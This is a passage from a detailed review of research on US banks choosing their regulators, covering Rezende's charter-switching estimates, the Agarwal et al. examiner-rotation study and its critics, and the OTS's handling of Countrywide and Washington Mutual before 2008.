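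Ratings improved for banks that switched in either direction, so the improvement cannot be explained simply by one agency being more lenient than the others. Suppose the OCC would give bad ratings to 14 percent of a group of banks and the states would give them to 10 percent. Moving those banks from the OCC to the states would lower the share with bad ratings by four percentage points, but moving them the other way would raise it by four. Improvement in both directions means that something about being new to a regulator is associated with a better rating, which Rezende finds consistent with regulators favouring the banks they attract.

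Favour is only one possible explanation. Banks switching in either direction would also gain if each moved to the agency that prefers its kind of business, as Millbrook did, or if both agencies accepted only banks that were already recovering.

State banks that moved to a national charter got the top rating, a 1, less than half as often as those that stayed. When Rezende used the whole five-point scale rather than a simple division between good and bad, ratings after a move to a national charter were, if anything, worse. OCC examiners seem to have tended to give newcomers a 2. An examiner who does not know a bank might choose the most common rating out of caution, which would raise some banks from a 3 and lower others from a 1. But an agency that wanted to please a new bank could also stop at 2, because a 1 brings hardly any further relief from fees or examinations. Ratings after a move from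 a national to a state charter improved on the five-point scale too.

### Using fees to separate cause from selection

To deal with selection, Rezende used supervisory fees as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether banks switch but has no other connection with their ratings. Because a bank with a poor rating often pays higher fees, he did not use the actual fees. He calculated what each bank would pay if it had a good rating and no sister banks, so that the fee depended only on its size.

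In 2012, a New York state bank with just under $50 million of assets paid about $13,000 a year in supervisory fees, while one just over that line paid about $37,000. The OCC would have charged either bank about $31,000. The smaller bank therefore saved $18,000 by holding a state charter, while the slightly larger bank would have saved $6,000 by holding a national one. If two such banks choose different charters, their health is unlikely to be the reason. Rezende controlled for a smooth effect of size on switching and ratings, so that the estimated effect of switching on ratings would depend only on the jumps and kinks in the fee schedules and the differences between states and years.

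Fees influenced switching. When the OCC's fee rose by 15 cents per $1,000 of assets relative to the state's, a fairly typical difference between banks in the sample, the share of national banks switching to state charters in a year rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

The full model has two equations, which Rezende estimated together:

bad rating if Xβ + γS + u > 0

switch if Zα + v > 0

S is 1 for a bank that switched and 0 otherwise. X is the bank's observable characteristics, and Z is the same characteristics plus the fees. The terms u and v represent everything the data do not show, and the model assumes that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. A positive correlation between u and v means banks that switch are worse than their accounts suggest, and a negative γ means switching helps.

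In the simple model for national banks, which ignores the second equation, γ is −0.43. A 12 percent chance of a bad rating corresponds to −1.18 on the scale of the bell curve, and adding −0.43 gives −1.61, or a chance of about 5 percent. In the full model γ is about −1.4, which gives −2.58, or about half of one percent. For state banks the estimated chance after switching is even smaller. Rezende found a positive correlation between u and v, the error terms of the two equations, so allowing for selection made the estimated effect of switching larger. On this reading, weak banks switch and still get good ratings.

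This result would be strong evidence if it came from the fees, but they probably contribute little to it. Rezende ran the model with five combinations of instrument and sample, and the estimated fall in bad ratings was always 11 or 12 percentage points for national banks and 14 for state banks. Some of this stability is automatic, because a 12 percent chance can't fall by more than 12 points. But γ itself also barely moved for national banks, staying between −1.36 and −1.56.

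The estimated effect stayed in that range even when the only instrument was the states' fees, which did not reliably predict whether a national bank would leave. The same was true for state banks with the OCC's fees. When Rezende measured switches over two years instead of one, the gap in fees no longer reliably predicted switches in either direction, but the estimated effects were again 11 and 14 points. Since the estimates hardly changed when the fees were poor predictors, they must depend mostly on information other than the fees.

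In this kind of model, the assumed bell curve is enough by itself to produce an estimate. Rezende accepts that the form of the model explains most of the difference between his simple and full results, but argues that the fees still help because better instruments make the estimates more precise. For state banks, the standard error of γ falls from 0.84 with the OCC's fees alone to 0.38 with both sets of fees. This supports his point about precision, but it does not show that the fees would give the same answer without the bell curve.

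The estimates for state banks look especially doubtful. The correlation between u and v is between 0.84 and 1.00, depending on the instrument. A value of 1.00 would mean that the hidden reasons for switching and for a bad rating are identical, which is hard to believe. The model also relies on only three bad ratings among switchers. The fall from 12 to 5 percent is therefore safer to quote than the fall to almost zero, although it does not solve the selection problem. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided that problem by studying a rotation of examiners that banks do not choose.

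### Failures among banks with the same rating

Rezende's other test, which does not depend on fees, compares failure rates. If examiners rate newcomers too generously, banks that switched should be riskier than banks with the same rating that stayed, and should fail more often. The financial crisis made it possible to check this. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years failed about three times as often between 2007 and 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, those that had switched failed about one and a half times as often.

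Rezende then followed 10,352 banks of all sizes, of which 289 failed or needed help from the FDIC between 1998 and 2012. After he controlled for their accounts and all their ratings, banks that had switched in the past four years were 2.7 times as likely to fail in a given year as those that had not. The failure rate for non-switchers was 0.27 percent a year, which implies 0.74 percent for recent switchers. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from about 1.2 to 6 times.

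When the model leaves out the ratings, recent switchers have an estimated 2.2 times the failure risk of non-switchers, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Rezende takes this as further support, since switchers stand out more when compared with banks that have the same rating. But the rise from 2.2 to 2.7 is small next to the uncertainty in either number. The 2.2 is also close to the doubling Rosen found for switches after 1991 when he compared banks by their accounts. Rosen and Rezende disagree less about the raw pattern of failures than their conclusions suggest. Rosen explained the pattern away with a test that ended before the crisis, while Rezende's data run through it.

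The failures make it harder to believe that new regulators simply picked the soundest applicants, since those banks should have failed less often. But the failures do not show why the ratings were too good. If a bank moves to the agency least worried about its office loans, and the office market then collapses, its rating will have been too generous even if the examiners rated it honestly. Rezende adds that CAMELS ratings are not designed to predict failure, so switchers might fail more often than their ratings suggest even if regulators did not favour them. Neither he nor Rosen claims that switching itself causes banks to fail.

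### Colonial, Vineyard and Silverton

Rezende describes three banks that changed charters shortly before they failed in 2009. Colonial Bank, of Alabama, changed its federal supervisor three times in eleven years. It joined the Federal Reserve System in 1997, took a national charter, under the OCC, in 2003 and returned to a state charter, under the FDIC, in 2008. The OCC had rated the bank 2 in 2007, but by 2008 its examiners had found problems and were preparing a downgrade. The OCC later told the FDIC's reviewers that the bank's managers had become argumentative and had looked for a new charter without telling it.

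If that account is fair, Colonial was shopping for a regulator. But its new supervisors, the FDIC and Alabama's banking department, did not cater to it for long, if at all. Three months after the switch, they downgraded its rating to 3.

Vineyard Bank switched from a state charter to a national one in 2006. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examined the bank before the switch and gave it a rating of 2. An OCC official later told Treasury auditors that the agency had not known about some steps Vineyard's previous regulators had taken to address problems at the bank, and that knowing about them would have affected the rating. The OCC gave Vineyard another 2 in 2007, but the auditors thought its examiners should have reached a different conclusion about the bank's risk controls. The auditors called the approval process flawed, but did not report that anyone had deliberately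 overlooked Vineyard's weaknesses.

Silverton Bank moved from a state charter to a national one in August 2007, and the OCC was slow to act on its problems. OCC examiners found significant weaknesses in May 2007 but kept the rating of 2 that Silverton's previous supervisors had given it. The OCC did not carry out its first full examination until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, although the rules required one within 12 months. It then lowered the rating from 2 to 5. The Treasury's auditors thought the OCC should have delayed the conversion until Silverton had dealt with the weaknesses.

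Auditors reviewed these banks because they had failed, so the cases can't show how often a switch goes wrong. But they show that a bank that switches can keep a better rating than it deserves because information gets lost or an examination comes late. Handovers can go wrong whichever way a bank switches, so they could account for part of Rezende's result without any agency trying to please a bank. Ending agencies' dependence on fees, the usual remedy for catering, would not fix bad handovers. Most of Rezende's data also predate the agencies' 2009 statement on conversions.

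### New banks and a recent conversion

Founders of a new bank also choose a charter, but the bank has no old rating to escape. *Why Do De Novo Banks Choose a National Charter?* (2010), an OCC working paper, covers more than 1,600 banks founded between 1998 and 2008 and finds a clear shift from national to state charters after 2003.

Cheaper or easier supervision might explain that shift, but some founders want strict supervision. *Banks can choose their own regulators* (University of Missouri, 2019) describes research finding that many new banks choose the strictest of the three federal regulators, whether or not they manage their own risks well. Their directors hope that this choice will improve the bank's reputation, since customers can find out who supervises a bank even though they can't see its rating. A founder may therefore pick a strict regulator for show, and the public may believe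 that the bank is more closely watched than it is. Studies that look only for moves to lenient agencies would miss this.

The argument about conversions resumed in 2024, when New York Community Bancorp (NYCB) ran into trouble. Federal Financial Analytics (2024), a consultancy, criticised the OCC for approving charter conversions in 2022 for NYCB and Flagstar, the bank it was combining with. The consultancy pointed to NYCB's fast growth, heavy commercial property lending and difficulty integrating the two businesses, and argued that conversions have a very bad record. This is one firm's opinion about one case, and a merger of that size could have caused trouble under any supervisor. The consultancy itself suggests that the OCC may have been complacent, which is a different fault from lowering standards to win a bank.

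## What happens when examiners are assigned and not chosen

State and federal regulators take turns examining state-chartered banks, so a bank does not choose who examines it next. A study of this rotation avoids the selection problem that Rezende could not fully solve.

Congress wanted this arrangement to save paperwork. The Riegle Act of 1994 required the federal agencies to work out when a state's report could replace one of their own, so that a bank would not face two examinations in the same year. By 1996 most states were taking part. Examiners came every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

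Agarwal and colleagues had confidential records of these examinations from 1996 to 2010. Their main sample contains about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks. A bank takes part in the rotation only if its last rating was 1 or 2, so the results concern banks that seemed sound when the examiners arrived. The economists dropped the roughly 10 percent of banks that showed no sign of rotating, most of them new or unusual institutions, and report that including them does not change the results.

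They compared each bank with itself, using an equation of this form:

rating = B + Q + βF + e

B is the bank's usual rating, which captures lasting differences between banks. Q is the effect of anything that hit all banks that quarter, such as a recession or boom, and e is chance. F is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. A higher rating is worse, so β measures how much harsher federal examiners are than state examiners.

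This works only if the schedule is unrelated to a bank's health. If federal examiners could time their exams for a bank's bad years, β would reflect that timing. Most banks did rotate roughly on time, and supervisors told the economists that many of the exceptions came from staffing problems, such as an examiner still busy at another bank. The two groups of banks also started with similar ratings. In early 1996, among banks outside the Federal Reserve System, the average was 1.54 where the FDIC had the first turn and 1.55 where the state did.

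### How much harsher the federal examiners were

The estimate of β, the gap between federal and state examiners' ratings, is 0.095 on a scale from 1 to 5. A bank's rating seldom changes, and the standard deviation of a typical bank's rating around its own average is only 0.311, so the gap is about a third of the usual variation. A gap of this size would arise if federal examiners rated roughly one bank in ten one notch worse than state examiners would have, and agreed with them about the rest. Allowing for differences in profits, size and capital reduces the gap only to 0.081.

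They also counted which agency was responsible for each downgrade.

| | Federal downgrades | State downgrades | Federal share | Federal downgrades for each state one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks shared by the Federal Reserve and a state | 476 | 179 | 73% | 2.7 |
| Banks shared by the FDIC and a state | 3,189 | 2,102 | 60% | 1.5 |
| All banks | 3,665 | 2,281 | 62% | 1.6 |
| All banks, downgrades to 3 or worse only | 1,886 | 844 | 69% | 2.2 |

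In the abstract of their 2014 article, Agarwal and colleagues write that federal regulators downgrade banks "almost twice as frequently" as state supervisors. The counts in their 2013 version give a ratio of 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for those that hurt a bank most. The phrase fits the earliest figures better. In *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, an American Banker article about the 2012 draft, Rehm reports that the FDIC made 65 percent of downgrades, or 1.9 for each one by a state.

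Counts of downgrades can also overstate a disagreement. In a group of 100 banks whose condition never changes, state examiners might rate 40 banks a 2 and the rest a 1, while federal examiners rate those 40 and ten others a 2. Each round of federal examinations then downgrades ten banks, and the next state round upgrades them again. Federal examiners make every downgrade, although the two sides agree about 90 banks and their average ratings differ by only 0.10. Real banks do change, so states downgrade them too, but the gap of 0.095 measures the disagreement better than the 62 percent.

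β is almost the same for the two federal agencies, at 0.096 for the Federal Reserve and 0.095 for the FDIC. In the counts, the Federal Reserve appears much further from the states than the FDIC does, but the counts don't adjust for which banks the examiners visited or when.

Federal examiners were harsher on all six components of the CAMELS rating. The gap was widest for management, at 0.119, and narrowest for liquidity, at 0.057. Management ratings depend most on judgement, so one would expect two honest teams to differ most on them. An examiner who wanted to please a bank could also do so through these ratings with the least risk of contradiction.

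### What the banks reported

Agarwal and colleagues then compared the banks' published accounts from the quarters after a federal examination with those from the quarters after a state one.

| | Typical value | Change in percentage points after a federal examination |
|---|---|---|
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 16.09% | +0.066 |
| Share of loans 90 days late or no longer earning interest | 1.16% | +0.038 |
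| Share of loans at least 30 days late | 2.66% | +0.044 |
| Return on assets | 0.96% | −0.017 |
| Loan growth | 2.96% | −0.049 (not statistically significant) |

These changes are much smaller than the change in ratings. For a bank with $100 million of assets, annual profit falls by $17,000 from about $955,000. The estimate for capital is only weakly significant. Bad loans probably rose because federal examiners made banks admit to losses they had been slow to record, not because the visits caused borrowers to stop paying. Most of the rise was in property loans. Profits fell mainly because banks set aside more money for losses and spent more on salaries and other running costs.

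The rotation data offer little support for bankers' common complaint that strict examiners make them lend less. The plausible effects on loan growth range from a fall of about 0.15 percentage points to a rise of about 0.05, so any reduction was small. But a bank that expects the state's examiners next year has little reason to rethink its lending, so a lasting change of supervisor could have a different effect.

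A bank in the rotation knows roughly when the federal examiners will come, so it can prepare by making temporary changes, which economists call window dressing. Agarwal and colleagues found some signs of this in the two quarters before a federal examination, when banks' costs, profits and bad loans began to move, though capital moved little. In their 2012 draft, they describe these changes as early signs of the same effects that follow the examination, which means that banks were reporting more bad loans before the examiners arrived. That makes a bank look worse, but its managers may prefer to report a bad loan before a strict examiner finds it.

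If banks tidy up more for federal examiners than for state ones, the true difference in strictness would be larger than 0.095, because federal examiners give worse ratings even though they see the banks in better shape. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound.

### Whether the alternation serves a purpose

A difference between state and federal examiners is not necessarily a fault. Perhaps state examiners do the routine check and federal examiners do the thorough one. A clinic may similarly have a nurse see most patients and a doctor see them less often, because a quick check catches most problems and costs less.

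Agarwal and colleagues have two reasons to doubt that state examiners merely support federal ones. Examiners in a supporting role would not normally overrule the federal agencies, but states made 55 percent of all upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 points at a first federal examination and recovered by 0.05 at the state examination that followed. The states were also most lenient, compared with the federal agencies, when the local economy was weak and banks most needed federal scrutiny.

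The economists describe the states as counteracting federal downgrades, but state examiners need not have set out to reverse them. In the example of the 100 banks, the states reverse every federal downgrade just by applying their usual standard. These reversals are still hard to reconcile with the analogy of a nurse and a doctor, because a state examiner who has the federal report and still gives a better rating must either disagree with it or believe that the bank has fixed the problem.

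The two examiners may also work like a good cop and a bad cop. Bankers might tell a friendly state examiner things they would hide from a federal one, and both agencies would then learn more. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened when the rotation began and state and federal examiners, who had both examined these banks in every cycle, started taking turns. Banks faced both kinds of examiner under either system, so the rotation should not have produced new information, but the stricter federal examiners now came half as often.

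The economists compared about a thousand banks with similar banks under the OCC and the OTS, which had no rotation, over the two years before and after the change. Ratings at the banks with rotation improved by 0.081 points relative to the others, and the share of loans they reported as bad fell by 0.15 percentage points. Changes in capital and profits were not statistically significant.

This suggests that the rotation made supervision more lenient, but the effect is larger than expected. If the stricter examiner had prevailed under the old system, and state examiners now led half the examinations and were more lenient by 0.095, the average rating should have improved by only about 0.05. Federal examiners may also have become more lenient, or the OCC and OTS banks may not have been a close enough match. The test also doesn't show whether a friendly examiner learns more when visiting alone,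 as bankers might be less open with a federal examiner in the room.

### Lenient states and failing banks

To judge which examiners were right, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what later happened to the banks. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40 percent wider in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation above average. It was about 65 percent wider where the rate of problem banks, those rated 4 or 5, was that far above average. The gap was also wider in states where banks had repaid less of the government's rescue money from the financial crisis, and in states where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at a larger discount.

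Examiners decide which banks are problem banks, so the link with problem banks is weaker evidence than it looks, and failures are a better test. But when the economists put all four measures into one equation, the link with failures falls from 0.037 to 0.001, while the link with problem banks remains. This may only mean that the two measures overlap too much to separate, but it leaves the case against lenient examiners based more on ratings than on failures.

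The economists also followed individual banks. If federal examiners had rated a bank worse than state examiners had, it was more likely to become a problem bank later. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap raised the likelihood by about 40 percent, even after they controlled for the bank's average past rating and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction. Their explanation is that federal examiners notice a weakness, state examiners delay the remedy by not insisting on it, and the bank gets worse. Another possible explanation is that federal examiners who have been harsh on a bank stay harsh, and their next rating is the 4 that makes it a problem bank.

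A local slump could also produce much of this pattern, because it causes banks to fail and seems to make state examiners more lenient. Failures and leniency would then occur together even if leniency never caused a failure. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they can't treat these links as cause and effect without further assumptions. They add that the best number of problem banks is not zero, because an economy needs some risky lending.

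### Why the states were more lenient

The local economy best explains the states' leniency. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 percent wider when growth in house prices was one standard deviation lower. Federal agencies have less reason to care where jobs are, but a state official may worry that a harsh rating will cause a bank to close or be sold to a larger one elsewhere, and that the area will lose jobs and loans as a result.

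A shortage of skill and money seems to matter too, though less. States with more experienced examiners were closer to the federal agencies, and there is weaker evidence that spending on training had the same effect. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the department's budget made no difference. The economists also used online CVs to work out how many former state examiners had gone on to jobs in finance. States whose examiners found such jobs more often were less lenient.

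That last result is also the main evidence against a simple version of the "revolving door", the idea that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. If that were the main problem, the states whose examiners move to banks most often should be the most lenient. But Agarwal and colleagues use the same figure to measure the quality of a state's examiners, and if good examiners are both stricter and more likely to be hired by banks, their quality could hide some effect of the revolving door. Other measures of corruption, such as convictions of public officials, had no clear connection with leniency either.

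The evidence on fees, which matter most for competition in laxity, is less clear. Only the states charge for these examinations, so a fee motive could explain why they are more lenient on average, but so could other differences between state and federal agencies. The economists did not know what each bank paid. They found that states were especially lenient with larger banks, by about 30 percent for each standard deviation of size, and larger banks pay higher fees. But larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change charters, any of which could also explain the leniency.

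Agarwal and colleagues changed their minds about this result. In January 2012 they presented it as a sign that banks may have captured their state supervisors, who would then be lenient to keep the banks and their fees. They called the evidence "far from conclusive", though the draft's abstract less cautiously listed regulatory capture among the explanations. By 2013 they thought that the effect of size could not distinguish between the explanations, and in the published abstract they reported finding no support for self-interest among regulators. That is a fair description of the tests they ran, but it does not mean that they tested the fee motive and rejected it.

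The later versions also reverse the 2012 draft's account of how states respond to federal downgrades. They report that states partly undo the federal agencies' tougher line with more frequent upgrades, whereas the draft reported that states tended to follow that line and did not systematically overturn it.

### The states' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state departments, replied to the draft in a letter in March 2012 (CSBS 2012). One of its factual objections was that the draft opens with Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, which no state supervised. This is correct, but it doesn't affect the economists' estimates, and they kept the example in 2013.

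The letter also says the economists misunderstood how examinations work. State and federal agencies share information, often send examiners to each other's examinations, and discuss ratings before they settle them. In a joint examination, the lead agency manages the process but does not decide the rating alone. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, told Rehm much the same and said the distinction is largely a matter of whose letterhead is on the report.

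Cooperation of this kind should make ratings more alike. If only the letterhead differed, there would be no gap in ratings. The economists also report that their results hold when they exclude the larger banks that the FDIC and the states examine jointly. If the agencies cooperate as closely as the letter describes, examiners working alone would probably disagree by more than 0.095.

CSBS also objected that a bank can change a great deal in the year or more between two examinations, so a downgrade doesn't prove that the earlier rating was wrong. This is true of any single bank, but federal examiners follow state examiners as often as the reverse, so a decline in the banks' condition should affect both sets of ratings equally. Amit Seru, one of the four economists, told Rehm that he saw no reason why such changes should show up in only one direction over 15 years.

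The letter is more convincing when it says that agencies can change ratings between examinations, and often did so during the financial crisis. The draft said that ratings do not change between examinations, and the 2013 version says that they rarely do. Interim changes could lead a researcher to attribute some downgrades to the wrong agency. But to create the whole gap, they would have to favour the states consistently, for years before the crisis as well as during it.

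The state supervisors were right to reject the assumption that a harsher rating must be the correct one. A state examiner may know that a local employer is about to reopen or that a bank's managers have handled worse problems before. The rotation measures the difference between state and federal ratings, which would be the same if the states were right and the federal agencies too harsh. Only the evidence on failures and problem banks supports the federal side, and it is the weaker half of the paper.

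The letter also argues that small state banks did not bring down the financial system. Its example is Citigroup, whose national banks the OCC supervised. In November 2008 those banks were running out of cash and the OCC was close to having to shut them, but their liquidity rating was still 3. The head of the OCC explained that the rating reflected the expected effect of a government rescue that the FDIC's board had not yet approved. The chairman of the FDIC answered that her agency did not rate other banks that way. Because the OCC takes no part in the rotation, this does not affect the comparison between states and the two federal agencies that do, but it is a reason not to conclude that federal supervisors are strict in general.

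Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Bill Haraf, then California's banking commissioner, complained to Rehm that two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve, which competes with the states for authority. Seru replied that nobody could have done the research without colleagues who had access to the ratings, and that the Federal Reserve had not influenced the text. The state supervisors wrote that they lacked the data to challenge the calculations. Their objection that the draft had no evidence of capture was stronger. Seru admitted to Rehm that he had no conclusive evidence of it, and the claim does not appear in the published article.

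### A stricter supervisor that stayed

A bank in the rotation returns to its lenient examiner within 18 months, so the rotation cannot show the effects of lasting strictness. The abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2011 offers a better test. Thrifts that had chosen the OTS got a new supervisor because Congress closed the agency, not because they had asked to move.

Granja and Leuz (2024), in *The Death of a Regulator*, used this change to study how strict supervision affects lending. When a strict supervisor forces a bank to admit its losses, the bank has less capital to support new loans, which could deepen a local slump. But strict supervision may also make a bank better at judging borrowers and managing its loans, which may allow it to lend more. Granja and Leuz found that supervision of the former OTS thrifts became stricter and that the thrifts' lending to small businesses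 rose.

This is consistent with the rotation, which showed no clear effect on loan growth, and it weakens the case for lenient supervision as a way to protect local credit. The timing calls for some caution, because the change came just after a housing crash, when firms that had specialised in home loans had good reasons to look for other business under any supervisor.

### What a shopper could gain

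Neither of these studies observes regulator shopping. They measure the difference in strictness that a shopping bank could exploit.

A state bank would gain very little by leaving the Federal Reserve System to have the FDIC as its federal supervisor, because both are harsher than the states by almost the same amount. The differences between states are larger. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states that attracted more new and relocating banks. Some founders may have chosen those states for their lenient examiners. But new banks also go where the economy is growing, and fast growth before 2008 often ended in a crash, when state examiners tend to be most lenient.

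The rotation provides no direct evidence about the choice between a state and a national charter. Agarwal and colleagues tried to extend their comparison to the OCC by including all banks and thrifts. In a simple comparison of banks with similar accounts, the OCC's ratings were 0.13 points worse than the states'. When they compared each bank only with itself, the difference was −0.03, with a margin of error so wide that the OCC could be much stricter than the states or much more lenient. The OCC may therefore appear stricter because of which banks it supervises.

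They also mention reports that many small banks switched from federal to state charters after the OCC took over from the OTS. That looks more like regulator shopping than anything in the rotation data, although the lower cost of a state charter could explain it just as well.

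## The Office of Thrift Supervision and the lenders it attracted before 2008

After the financial crisis, investigators read the emails and examination reports of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and questioned its officials. These sources give direct evidence of why a lender moved to the OTS and what the agency wanted. Much of this evidence comes from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis. Most of the rest comes from a Senate subcommittee and the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC, who audit those agencies.

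### How the OTS presented itself to lenders

The OTS, which Congress created after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, was part of the Treasury but was funded mainly by fees from thrifts. According to *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (Thorson, 2010), by the Treasury's inspector general, a single thrift, Washington Mutual, provided up to 15 percent of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008. Other accounts give 12 to 15 percent. In *Neglect and Inaction*, the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argued that both the OTS and the OCC were reluctant to do anything that might cause a bank to leave and take its fees with it.

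The agency's leaders were proud of how little they interfered. In 2003 its director, James Gilleran, posed for a photograph with a chainsaw, about to cut through a pile of regulations tied in red tape. According to ProPublica's summary of a 2008 *Washington Post* investigation, the OTS called the institutions it supervised "customers" and wanted them to "operate with a wide breadth of freedom from regulatory intrusion."

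A need for fees cannot fully explain this attitude. John Reich, who became director of the OTS in 2005, also appears in the photograph, but he was then vice chairman of the FDIC, which charges nothing for examinations. The FDIC printed the picture in its annual report, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Many officials in those years sincerely believed that banks could manage their own risks.

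Under Reich, the OTS also opposed a joint attempt to restrain risky mortgages. In late 2005 the federal agencies drafted guidance telling lenders to check whether borrowers could still afford their payments once a low starting rate ended. Reich objected that thrifts had "the know-how to manage these products through all kinds of economic cycles." The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that his agency's opposition helped delay the guidance by almost a year.

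Bankers' associations and members of Congress fought the guidance too. Susan Bies, then a Federal Reserve governor, recalled that people at the Fed worried stricter rules for its banks would give an advantage to mortgage lenders it did not supervise. This resembles the problem in Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, where regulators set low standards to protect their banks' business even though they have no fees to lose.

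### Countrywide's change of regulator

Countrywide Financial, the largest mortgage lender in the country, had two federal supervisors in 2006. The OCC supervised its national bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the holding company that owned it. If Countrywide converted the bank to a thrift, the OTS would supervise both.

One of Countrywide's disputes with its supervisors was about appraisals, which are professional estimates of a house's value. A lender needs an honest appraisal to know whether it could recover its money by selling the house, but loan officers want a high one because otherwise the loan may fall through. The OCC and the Federal Reserve therefore barred loan officers at large banks from helping to choose the appraiser. According to ProPublica, a former Countrywide executive told the *Washington Post* that the OTS "sold themselves on having a more liberal interpretation"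 of this restriction. The executive is unnamed, but Kim Scherer, the OCC's top examiner at Countrywide, also described a dispute over appraisals. She told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive, and David Sambol, the president, thought the OCC's position would be "killing the business." Scherer was not a neutral witness either, because her agency lost Countrywide to the OTS.

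The other dispute was about option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. The minimum payment was based on a very low introductory rate, and borrowers could keep paying it after that rate expired. Suppose a family borrows $400,000 for 30 years, and the minimum payment, based on a rate of 1 percent, is about $1,290 a month. Once the true rate rises to 7 percent, the monthly interest is about $2,330. If the family still pays only the minimum, the lender adds the unpaid $1,040 to the loan each month. After about five years, the lender recalculates the payment on the larger debt at the market rate, and it may jump to far more than the family can afford.

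Before a meeting with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) on 13 July 2006, Countrywide staff prepared an internal briefing paper, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later obtained. They wrote that OTS regulation of holding companies was "not as intrusive as that of the Federal Reserve", that the OTS rarely conducted extensive on-site examinations, and that people generally considered it the less sophisticated regulator.

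On 12 August, Mozilo wrote to colleagues that the Federal Reserve seemed to be "troubled by pay options while the OTS is not," referring to option ARMs. He pointed out that these loans made up a large part of the company's business and profits, and that the Federal Reserve might force a decision sooner than the company would like. John McMurray, the chief risk officer, replied the next day that the OTS appeared "both more familiar and more comfortable with Option ARMs."

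The OTS attracted Mozilo because he worried that his existing supervisor would restrict a profitable product, and the OTS probably would not. This differs from choosing a regulator for its familiarity with a type of loan, which can be a respectable reason.

Countrywide publicly gave a different reason. National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion* reports that the company announced its decision after "several months of strategic analysis" and said it was better placed to grow with a single primary regulator. This was a real advantage, since the OTS would replace two agencies. Countrywide may well have wanted both a simpler arrangement and a more lenient one.

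Countrywide applied for the conversion on 6 December 2006, and the OTS approved it on 5 March 2007. The agency said in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007) that it had considered input from the Federal Reserve and the OCC and had attached numerous conditions. Countrywide's old supervisors therefore had a chance to raise concerns, but the OTS made the decision. Mozilo said that the new charter "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives," according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*.

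The OTS courted lenders like Countrywide. After Reich took over, it began what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calls an "outreach effort" and promoted many of the benefits that Countrywide was considering. In a later review of one of its regions, the OTS listed Countrywide's conversion among the major developments of the previous two years. It also mentioned that Wachovia, a large bank, had bought a thrift and was using the thrift charter for nationwide mortgage lending, partly because of the charter's benefits.

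This is one of the best-documented cases of regulator shopping. The emails show why Countrywide switched, which Rezende's figures on ratings before and after a switch could not show. They are much less useful for judging how the OTS supervised the company. Countrywide spent less than 16 months as an independent thrift before Bank of America bought it in July 2008, and it had made many of its worst loans while the OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised it.

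### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual (WaMu) was already a thrift, so it did not have to change regulators to get OTS supervision. It was the agency's largest institution, with $307 billion of assets when it failed. If the OTS favoured WaMu, it was catering to a lender it already supervised.

In 2004 OTS examiners noticed that WaMu planned to grow by at least 10 percent a year while moving into riskier lending. They asked it to put the new approach in writing and have its board approve the document. The result was the "High Risk Lending Strategy," as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recounts in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. From 2005 WaMu moved away from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards option ARMs and subprime loans, which go to people with weak credit records. It did so partly to compete with Countrywide and partly to increase profit. In 2006 WaMu estimated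 that its margin on an option ARM was nearly six times its margin on a fixed-rate loan.

OTS examiners saw the problems at WaMu and recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies between 2004 and 2008, by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' count. According to Thorson, borrowers could state their income without proving it on 73 percent of WaMu's option ARMs, and in 2007 the bank had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside brokers who brought in loans. The OTS wrote in its 2005 report to WaMu that a favourable market might be "masking potentially higher credit risk." Its examination hours at WaMu rose every year, from about 17,000 in 2003 to over 31,000 in 2007, the equivalent of more than 15 people working full time.

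The OTS gave WaMu a composite CAMELS rating of 2 every year from 2001 to 2007. A bank rated 2 should have only moderate weaknesses that its managers are able and willing to correct. WaMu's managers had repeatedly promised to correct the same weaknesses, and Thorson found it hard to understand how the bank kept its rating. When the OTS lowered the composite rating to 3 in February 2008, it still left the rating for management at 2.

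The FDIC kept its own internal score for each large bank it insured. Jon Rymer, the FDIC's inspector general, compared these scores with the Office of Thrift Supervision's ratings in his written evidence to the Senate (Rymer 2010, *Hearing on the Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision*).

| Date | OTS composite rating (1 best, 5 worst) | FDIC internal rating (A least risk, E most) |
|---|---|---|
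| January 2003 | 2 | B |
| July 2004 | 2 | B/C |
| June 2007 | 2 | C |
| March 2008 | 3 | D |
| June 2008 | 3 | E |

The FDIC was clearly worried earlier, but the table makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The FDIC's score covers risks that may appear later, while examiners in practice use CAMELS to describe a bank's current condition, and WaMu was profitable while house prices were rising. The FDIC also did not challenge the rating of 2 until 2008.

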